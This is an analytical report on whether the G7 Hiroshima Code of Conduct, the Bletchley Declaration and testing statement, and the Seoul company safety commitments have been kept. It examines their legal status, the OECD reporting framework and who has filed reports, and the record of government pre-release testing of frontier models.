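# Have the G7 Code of Conduct and the Bletchley and Seoul AI Commitments Been Kept?

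## What was promised, and what would count as keeping it

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made international promises about how they will build, test and control advanced AI. The main ones are the code of conduct that the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued in October 2023; the agreements from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England a few days later; and the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All of them are voluntary, so nobody has a legal duty to keep them and there is no penalty for breaking them.

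Most of the promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies at Seoul limited theirs to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Because this definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it in 2026, and a company that has fallen behind can argue that it no longer has any frontier models to make promises about. The governments at Bletchley also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. The G7 used the looser term "advanced AI systems".

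### The promises in order

- May 2023, Hiroshima. In their summit communiqué, the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023), the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, and to hold discussions there by the end of the year.
- 30 October 2023, the G7 Code of Conduct. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers of advanced AI to commit to a code of eleven actions, and in the code itself the G7 promised to propose ways of monitoring whether developers carry them out.
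- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, China and the United States among them, and the European Union promised one another to cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI and, "as appropriate", to act on them. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies backed government involvement in testing new models.
- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments, in public, that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit and would hold back any model whose risks they could not control.
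- 10–11 February 2025, Paris. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by the count of The Tribune, an Indian newspaper; the United States and the United Kingdom refused. For the companies that had signed at Seoul, this summit was the deadline.
- February 2026, New Delhi. Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI, and a group of AI companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages.

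The New Delhi company pledges have little to do with the severe risks that were the focus at Bletchley and Seoul. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complaining that participants had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

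Several terms from the earlier summits are still in use. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the company says it must act, or beyond which it calls the risk intolerable. The halt pledge is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Pre-deployment testing is testing by outsiders before a model's release. These outsiders are mainly government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (founded at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

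### What makes a promise voluntary in law

The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on clarifying international law, has taken up agreements of this general type, and its drafting committee presented a provisional definition in June 2026. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that such an agreement is in writing, its participants are states or international organisations, and "as such" it creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. The words "as such" leave room for other legal effects. A non-binding text may still matter when lawyers interpret a treaty, and it may bind a participant under its own domestic law. But a state does not break international law merely by ignoring such an agreement.

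Whether a text is legally binding depends on what its participants intended, and drafters signal that intention through vocabulary. According to Jeremy Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British Foreign Office, treaties have articles in which states "agree", while non-binding instruments have paragraphs in which participants "accept" or "decide". Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, classes joint statements and joint communiqués as non-binding, and the G7 texts of May and October 2023 have those titles. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve".

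Sometimes a text's legal status is explicit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the official notice of the EU member states' vote on the Paris statement, gives the subject of the vote as "Approval of an NBI", meaning a non-legally binding instrument. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) describes nearly every initiative in it as "voluntary" or "non-binding".

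The Seoul commitments fall outside even this category. Fife's committee deliberately left the phrase "other entities" out of its definition because readers might have taken it to cover private bodies, which are outside its topic. A company's promise to a government is therefore closer, in law, to a publicly announced company policy. Yet the Seoul commitments have the firmest wording of the group. The companies "undertake" and "commit", where the governments at Bletchley mostly resolved and encouraged, and Hill classes "undertaking" as treaty language. Firm wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but it gives nobody a remedy. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added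 that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

### Who can break which promise

The texts also differ in whom an outsider can hold to them. At Seoul, companies signed by name, so anyone can compare the text with the conduct of a signatory such as Amazon or the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, was updated on 7 February 2025 to add more, and the total later came to 20.

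Governments signed separate texts at Seoul, which are easy to confuse with the company commitments. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as signatories of a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU as signatories of a ministerial statement. In the ministerial statement, governments set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. China had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministerial statement, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A Chinese company had, however, signed the company commitments the day before.

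Only states endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they affirm that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no company signed it, so no company can break it. It would also be hard for a government to break, because the Declaration's only dated expectation was that the participants would meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul.

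The G7 Code is the reverse case, because it addresses companies that never signed it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" and leaves open which organisations "may endorse" it. Several sentences nevertheless begin "Organizations commit to", although governments issued the text. A developer that has never endorsed the Code can disregard all eleven actions without breaking its word. It comes much closer to making a promise once it files a report under the G7 reporting framework, a questionnaire about how organisations apply the Code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework and opened it in February 2025, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil society group that follows the process.

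The Bletchley agreement on testing fits none of these patterns well. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, in which the host recorded what participants had "recognised". Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but China did not. The participants had no text to sign. It is debatable whether the companies promised anything definite that day.

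### Four tests of a kept promise

Whether a promise was kept can be judged in at least four ways, and the results do not always agree in practice. Delivery is whether the promised act took place, and on time. Content is whether what the company or government delivered includes what it promised. Practice is whether the company or government then behaves accordingly. Effect is whether the promise led to anything that would not have happened anyway.

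In its simplest form, the Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Suppose a developer, Firm A, signed at Seoul and posted a framework on its website on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. Firm A would have met the requirement to publish on time.

Checking the content requires reading the document. The signatories had agreed, among other things, to set thresholds, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. Suppose Firm A's framework does all of this, so Firm A passes this check too. Its threshold for intolerable risk is a model that could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. The framework also requires a fixed set of tests before every release and forbids release until the safeguards hold.

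In August a competitor releases a stronger model. Firm A has its own model nearly ready, but the full set of tests takes three weeks. Its managers give the testing team five days and release the model with half of the tests unfinished. Firm A has now failed on practice, though its earlier passes still stand. The framework on its website has not changed, so an observer who looks only there will record the promise as kept.

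On a fair reading, Firm A has broken both the Seoul commitments and its own rules. The signatories undertook to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. The framework was supposed to be evidence of the conduct. But the companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes in public. If Firm A had deleted its testing rule in July and given its reasons, the August release would have complied with the framework then in force. The argument would then have returned to whether the shortened framework still contained what the signatories had agreed to at Seoul.

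The test of effect is whether the promise was worth obtaining. Suppose Firm A had a draft framework before it was invited to Seoul, because large customers had been asking for one. The promise may then have changed little except the publication date. OpenAI, a signatory, was in a similar position. In the UK government's announcement, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, pointed to "the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". Seoul therefore cannot have caused the first version, adopted in 2023, though it may have influenced later ones. The announcement allowed for such cases, since companies were to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". A company that would have published anyway has still kept its word, so it can pass the other three tests and fail this one.

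### Why the later tests are harder

Checking delivery takes little more than a web browser and a date. People dispute some marginal cases, such as whether a draft counts or whether a firm with no frontier model owes a framework at all, but two people who check the same page will usually agree.

Content can also be checked from public documents, but the wording is vague. For example, companies should define their thresholds with input from governments "as appropriate", which leaves the amount of input unclear. A reader has to turn such phrases into yes-or-no questions, and different readers will do it differently.

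Outsiders cannot see most of what companies do in practice. The nearest thing to a systematic measurement is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier set of promises that companies made from July 2023. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

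Those figures measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence. A company that guarded its weights very well but, for sensible security reasons, did not say how would score the same as a company that did nothing. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised the White House that they would publish such evidence. The Seoul signatories did promise public transparency about implementation, except for material that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets. That exception covers a good deal of what an outsider would need to judge Firm A's August release, so the evidence is likely to come from staff, outside testers, or governments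 with access that the public lacks. The halt pledge is even harder to check, because it can be tested only when a model crosses a threshold, and the company usually does the measuring.

Even complete access to a company's files might not show whether a promise changed its behaviour, because researchers would also need to know what would have happened if nobody had made the promise. They can compare the same company before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that stayed out, but both methods are weak. Companies that sign early may already have been doing the work. In the White House study, earlier signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, tended to score higher. That result is equally consistent with the promises changing behaviour and with better-prepared companies signing sooner. At Seoul, so many of the leading developers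 signed at once that few comparable companies were left outside.

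## The G7 Code of Conduct and the reports companies file under it

Of the three main sets of promises, only the G7 Code of Conduct has a regular system of public reports. Organisations fill in the OECD's questionnaire each year, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. This makes it easy to see who has reported, but it is much harder to tell who has carried out the Code's eleven actions, partly because of how the G7 worded them.

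### The eleven actions

The G7 did not group the numbered actions, but they cover roughly four areas: controlling risks, telling others about them, handling data and AI-generated content, and deciding what to spend money on.

Actions 1, 2 and 6 are about controlling risks. Developers should test their systems before and after release, using independent testers as well as their own staff. They should also watch for misuse once a system is in use and guard it against theft, including theft of model weights by insiders. The G7's list of dangers to test for is fairly specific for a text from 2023. It includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city". But the duty attached to the list is weak: organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks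 as appropriate". This wording sets no minimum amount of testing, so a developer that spent one afternoon testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have devoted attention to that risk.

Under Actions 3, 4 and 5, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents with other developers and governments, and disclose how they manage risk. Action 3 contains perhaps the easiest sentence in the Code to check. Developers should publish transparency reports "for all new significant releases", and these should include the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. An outsider can see whether a release came with a report, but the developer decides which releases are significant and how much detail to give. Action 4 is looser, since developers share information "as appropriate" and may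 withhold anything that involves their intellectual property.

Under Action 7, the G7 wanted developers to help users recognise AI-generated material, for example through watermarks, but only "where technically feasible". Under Action 11, organisations "are encouraged to" take appropriate measures on training data, privacy and copyright. The only firm wording there is that they should comply with applicable legal frameworks, which they were already required to do.

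In Actions 8, 9 and 10, the G7 asked companies to prioritize safety research, AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease, and international technical standards. It didn't specify how much money or what share of their budgets companies should spend on these, so any company with a safety team and a health project can reasonably claim to be doing them.

The Code's introduction also contains something close to a prohibition, that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This resembles the halt pledge that companies made at Seoul about seven months later, but the Code sets no threshold. Because it does not require anyone to define a substantial risk in advance, nobody can show that a company has reached one.

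Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The G7 wrote one text for companies, universities and public bodies in countries with very different laws, and presented it as guidance to use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A stricter text would have suited fewer of them. But five of the eleven headings contain a qualifier such as "appropriate" or "where technically feasible", so an outsider could prove a breach of those five only if a developer behaved very badly.

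### How a company reports

The OECD's questionnaire is the monitoring tool that the G7 had promised. Seventeen organisations helped to shape it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025; HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process). Several of the companies that would answer the questions therefore helped to write them. The OECD then tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, before opening the first full version (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*).

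That first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it does or pays for
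- what it does for wider human interests, such as education and public health

Each theme corresponds to one or more of the Code's actions. For Action 7, on AI-generated content, the OECD mainly asked what a company does to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether and how it uses labels or watermarks. Companies could answer at any length, and the OECD published each answer in full under the company's name. OECD staff later compared the answers and concluded that most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. No one in this process checked images from a company's system for watermarks.

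Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation must answer every question, attest that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. Under the same terms, the OECD secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. On the page where it publishes the reports, the OECD adds that listing an organisation neither endorses its practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

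The only sanction is removal from the OECD's list, which the OECD may impose if an organisation knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts out of line with its own report. Because the secretariat does not check the substance of reports, it would usually have to learn of either from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

A company on the list has itself promised to follow the Code, because under the same rules the OECD lists organisations that "commit to" the Code and complete the form.

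In May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which has 31 numbered questions, many with several follow-ups, and combines tick boxes with written answers. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or only use them, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role. Several new questions cover topics central to the later summits. The OECD now asks how an organisation sets the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, with a reference to the Seoul commitments; who has the authority to release a model, and on what evidence; and whether any government AI institute takes part in its testing. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its usual decision process instead.

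Tick boxes make it possible to count answers, which was hard with free text, but they also let a company answer while disclosing very little. For example, a company can tick a box on the new form to say that it stores its model weights in "secure, access-controlled environments". Most companies in the White House study scored zero on the security of model weights. Others could later hold this public statement against the company, but the wording covers anything from a password to a guarded vault.

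A few of the boxes on copyright read more like legal defences than safeguards. A company can tick a box to state that its training "comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is close to an argument AI developers use in American courts to defend training on copyrighted work.

### Who has reported

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Its paper *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 organisations that reported under version 2.0 between June and September 2026. Four more reports appeared in November, bringing the total under version 2.0 to 35 by the end of the month. Of these 35 organisations, 16 had also reported in 2025 and 19 were new.

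The record of the best-known model developers is mixed.

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 to report | Reported under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
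| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta's absence is the most striking, because Meta was among the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer than half of the 17 had reported by late 2025. A few of them test or study AI rather than develop it, so they had less reason to file.

When version 2.0 launched, the OECD (2026) named 56 organisations that had pledged to complete a report on the new form. Comparing those names with the list of published reports shows that 21 of them (38%) had done so by 30 November. The other 35 include Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. None of them has broken its pledge yet, because the pledge had no deadline. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis, but in November it gave 15 January 2027 as the cut-off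 for the analytical report it is preparing. Another 14 organisations, including Anthropic, reported without having been on the list of pledges.

The annual reporting rule is a stricter test. By 30 November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had gone more than twelve months without reporting again. Amazon was a month overdue. SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks had last reported in April 2025. The OECD gives a gap of more than a year as one ground for removing an organisation, but its public list still showed all nine old reports. The OECD did not treat the rule as strict in its launch announcement either, where it said that organisations "are invited to" update their reports annually. Organisations that first reported in spring 2025 also could not have met a twelve-month deadline on the new form, because the OECD did not launch it until 28 May 2026.

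Support from a national government seems to increase reporting. In the notice *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named seven Japanese companies that intended to take part, and the OECD published reports from all seven that April. Organisations from Japan, which had started the Hiroshima process, filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025. French organisations filed none that year, but they filed ten of the 35 new reports in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0 in Paris. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported in either year.

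To file a report, an organisation must also be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or in a place that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that officially support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not file, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria. No Chinese developer is on the list.

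A rising total does not mean more frontier developers are reporting. The OECD designed version 2.0 partly to attract smaller firms, and it has done so. The 2026 reports include one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, one from a freelancing platform and one from a preparatory school in South Korea. But the G7 wrote the Code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Among those developers, Cohere was the only newcomer in 2026, and Amazon dropped out, at least for now.

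### What is in the reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) was the first analysis of the reports and covered the first 20. According to the OECD's summary of the main findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations used several layers of safeguards, and larger technology firms were more advanced in assessing risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public cannot see. Most organisations worked with academics and governments, but their contact with civil society groups was less developed.

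Findings that show differences between groups of organisations are more informative. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that every participant reported a layered approach to managing risk. Such uniformly favourable answers don't help distinguish good practice from bad. The review also found that openness about training data was inconsistent, with full documentation for some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and much less from other developers. Companies also had less reason to exaggerate these differences.

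Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two Washington research organisations, read 24 reports and were more critical. They also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 responses to a survey. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results reflect the views of interested people and do not represent the AI field as a whole. Even in this group, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

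The reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues' appendix lists 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. The Korean preparatory school filed 14. Page counts are a poor guide to quality, since a short report can link to long documents and a long one can be mostly padding. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, but marked several sections as not applicable, saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

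The quality of the evidence was a bigger problem. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave figures, such as error rates or test scores, that would show whether these worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. This second failing is probably worse for judging whether a promise was kept, because a reader who cannot tell an existing safeguard from an intended one cannot know whether the company has done anything.

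Some of the leading model developers were among the vaguer respondents. Bogen and colleagues found that some relied heavily on documents they had already published on their own terms, and said little about how the policies in those documents operate. Others gave brief answers with links. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, more often answered the question in the report itself. If a company later rewrites a linked page, it in effect changes its 2025 report, and a reader in 2027 may be unable to find out what it originally claimed.

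The OECD's questions were partly to blame, because many of them asked whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer yes and add a sentence. Version 2.0 fixes some of this. The OECD now asks who decides whether to release a system, what evidence they need and whether the board oversees AI risk, all of which Bogen and colleagues had wanted covered. Most questions now also have a field for the tools and metrics an organisation uses, but the OECD asks for the name of the metric and not the result. The new form has no question on whether anyone outside the organisation has audited the report, although Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies disclose this.

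The first results from version 2.0 came out in November and December 2026. The most detailed so far concern AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence, for example by sending messages or changing files. The G7 did not mention agents in 2023, though it referred to the risks of "tool use". According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that had reported by September build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen describe how their risk management covers agents over a system's whole life, and eight describe assessments of the full system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can access.

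These figures are more precise than any from the first round, and they show a gap that the organisations themselves disclosed. Six of the 26 organisations that use or build agents do not report a specific way of identifying what could go wrong. The gap between 26 and eight matters more, because much of an agent's danger comes from what it can access. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage with access to a company's payment system. The other 20 organisations report a way of identifying risks, but that count does not measure how good their practices are, and the OECD's published figures do not show whether the frontier developers are among the 20 or the six.

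### Publicity or better management

The obvious criticism of the reports is that they are publicity that nobody can check. Bogen and colleagues put it more mildly, writing that observers and companies may come to see them as "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise". The evidence that nobody can check them is strong by the standards of this area. The OECD states that it does not verify the reports, and anyone can read them and look for figures or outside audits. The evidence that they are publicity is more mixed. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers combined real content with promotion, but they also found detailed and technical reports, particularly from large companies that sell software to other businesses.

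Supporters reply that the main benefit comes before publication. To answer 39 questions, a company has to bring together its engineers, lawyers, security staff and managers, who may discover that they use the same words differently or that nobody is responsible for some task. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *Reporting Framework*, promotes this as a reason to take part. Participants reported clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams, which the OECD described as an unexpected benefit.

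The best evidence for this reply comes from the University of Tokyo study, in which Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven of the 11 were Japanese and four were American. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft took part, but Anthropic did not. Many interviewees said that preparing the report had improved coordination across departments and led them to rethink their own practices. They also had different audiences in mind, including regulators, business customers, shareholders and students looking for jobs, which helps explain why the reports vary so much.

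These accounts should be taken seriously because the interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals, which gave them some freedom to complain, and they did criticise the unclear questions, repetition and length. But most of them had written the reports, and people tend to see some value in a task they have spent weeks on. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and some sessions included several companies. Ema and colleagues do not say how many interviewees reported a benefit, and they give no example of a safety practice that changed because of the reporting. Some companies had mostly reorganised information that was already public, so reporting may have tidied their documentation without changing much else.

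In a survey, Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had filed reports whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policy. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no, but their report on the survey gives no tally of the replies.

The criticism and the reply can both be right, because a report can help the people who write it and still leave outsiders unable to judge whether the company keeps its promises. The internal benefit may be reason enough for a company to take part, but it is not enough for a government that wants to know whether the Code works, because better coordination between departments is not one of the eleven actions.

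Companies have resisted having their reports scored and ranked, which would be the most direct way to make the reports more useful to outsiders. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants some scoring criteria and a sample ranking, and several participants objected strongly. They worried that low scores would punish openness and drive organisations out of a voluntary scheme. Ema and colleagues came to agree that simple rankings would do harm, since companies would start writing for the score. The concern about openness has some merit, because a company that admits a weakness should not rank below one that hides it. But without any comparison, a careful company gains little over a careless one. Bogen and colleagues suspected that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

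The OECD, a source of the more favourable assessments, has an interest in the scheme's success. It developed the questionnaire, runs the scheme, recruits participants and publishes the main analyses of the results. This interest sometimes shows in how it describes those results. In its press release on the 2025 analysis, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it was relying on the developers' own reports, which it had not checked. In its summary of the findings, it called the scheme a "quiet but significant revolution". The 2026 posts are worded more carefully and usually make clear that organisations "report" a practice. The OECD also gives participants space on its website. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the case for the scheme comes from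 Salesforce, a software company that has reported in both years.

Researchers outside the OECD are less independent of the companies than one might like. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one co-author of the Brookings study had moved to a policy job at Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. Brookings disclosed both facts, and the study's conclusions are not flattering to large companies. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) presents NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, as a case study of good practice. An NTT employee wrote the account, which also describes how the company joined the task force that designed the questionnaire.

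None of these studies compared what a company reported with what it did. The nearest substitute would be to compare an organisation's reports over time, checking whether plans from 2025 had become practices by 2026 and whether any claims had disappeared. This is possible for the first time because 16 organisations have now reported twice, though the change of questionnaire will complicate it. The OECD has not said whether its next analysis, which will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027, will include such a comparison.

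## Bletchley: the promise to let governments test models before release

When people accuse an AI company of breaking its Bletchley promise, they usually mean a promise to let governments test new models before release. The Bletchley Declaration does not contain that promise. If the companies made it at all, they did so in the testing session on the summit's second day.

### Three documents from one summit

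The Declaration is mainly a joint description of the problem. In the UK government's published text, the signatories warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or through misuse. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own national policies in response, including better tools for testing models and more expertise inside government. But they treated testing mainly as a job for developers. No signatory promised to test any particular model, and none asked for access to one before its release. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

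In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs on 27 October, a few days before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) also lists a policy from a seventh company, Inflection, and gives the nine areas the request covered, including security, testing, the reporting of vulnerabilities and the labelling of AI-generated material.

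One of the nine, "responsible capability scaling", was an early version of the safety framework that companies later promised at Seoul. A developer would decide in advance which risks to watch for, whom to tell if they appeared, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause. The government published its own list of suggested practices at the same time but told companies they did not have to follow it. The companies described their policies before the summit opened, as Donelan had asked, but she had not asked them to promise to keep those policies.

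The testing statement is the only one of the three documents that includes both governments and companies. All seven companies that had published policies took part in the session, along with Mistral AI and xAI.

### What the participants agreed to

According to the UK government's record, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They said tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", but were much less clear about who would do what. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which could mean running the tests, paying someone else to run them, or just checking that they had been run. Developers accepted a responsibility to test their own models, but the record does not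 say that any company agreed to give a model to a government.

A company that wanted to comply would have had to guess at most of the details. "Next generation" could mean every new release or only a large jump in capability. The participants did not say what access testers would get, although this largely determines what a test can find. Someone using the same chat window as the public will learn much less than someone who can switch off the model's safety filters or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A test "before" deployment could start three months ahead or the day before. Nobody had agreed to delay the release or change the model if the testers found something alarming.

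The statement is also narrower than most accounts suggest, because the governments' role applied to models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies in the session were American, so on a literal reading the US government was responsible for ensuring that someone tested their models. The participants qualified this by adding that governments would work with others that had "aligned interests", and that countries where a model is in use remained responsible for protecting their citizens. Even so, the text gives Britain a better claim to test the models of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, than those of OpenAI or Meta.

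British ministers described the outcome in firmer terms. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had to their models. Donelan repeated the phrase "landmark agreement" before a House of Commons committee that December. A UK Government press release was closer to the text, saying only that governments "have a role in seeing that external safety testing" takes place.

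Reporters and lawyers had to choose between these versions. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, wrote that the companies had agreed that government agencies would test their models before and after deployment. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) was more cautious, noting that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

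### The first year of testing

By February 2024, three months after its launch, the UK institute had reported that it was testing advanced systems before deployment, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). The models it could use before release included Google's Gemini Ultra.

The gaps in the statement were already causing problems. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to tell them how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short item on a Financial Times report. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the institute had found risky.

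By spring the arrangement looked weak. Politico reported, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the institute before deployment. Only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center called the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that, as an American company, it should only have to comply with American rules. Others at the companies worried that testing could expose trade secrets or delay releases.

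The Center concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. That may be right in general, but this episode is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. The wording about models "developed within their countries" gives Meta's argument some support. Clark also had a point about the practical difficulty, because the institute was less than six months old and the companies still did not know how long its tests would take.

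Readers of the Center's newsletter also disagreed about whether there had been any commitment to break. One suspected that the "agreement" was only the session statement, which contained no specific commitments. Another thought that the companies had probably made a verbal or handshake agreement, because none of them denied it when reporters asked, and that they had broken its spirit without breaking any specific written commitment. The second reading fits the public evidence better, because a company that had promised nothing could have told Politico so, and none seems to have done that.

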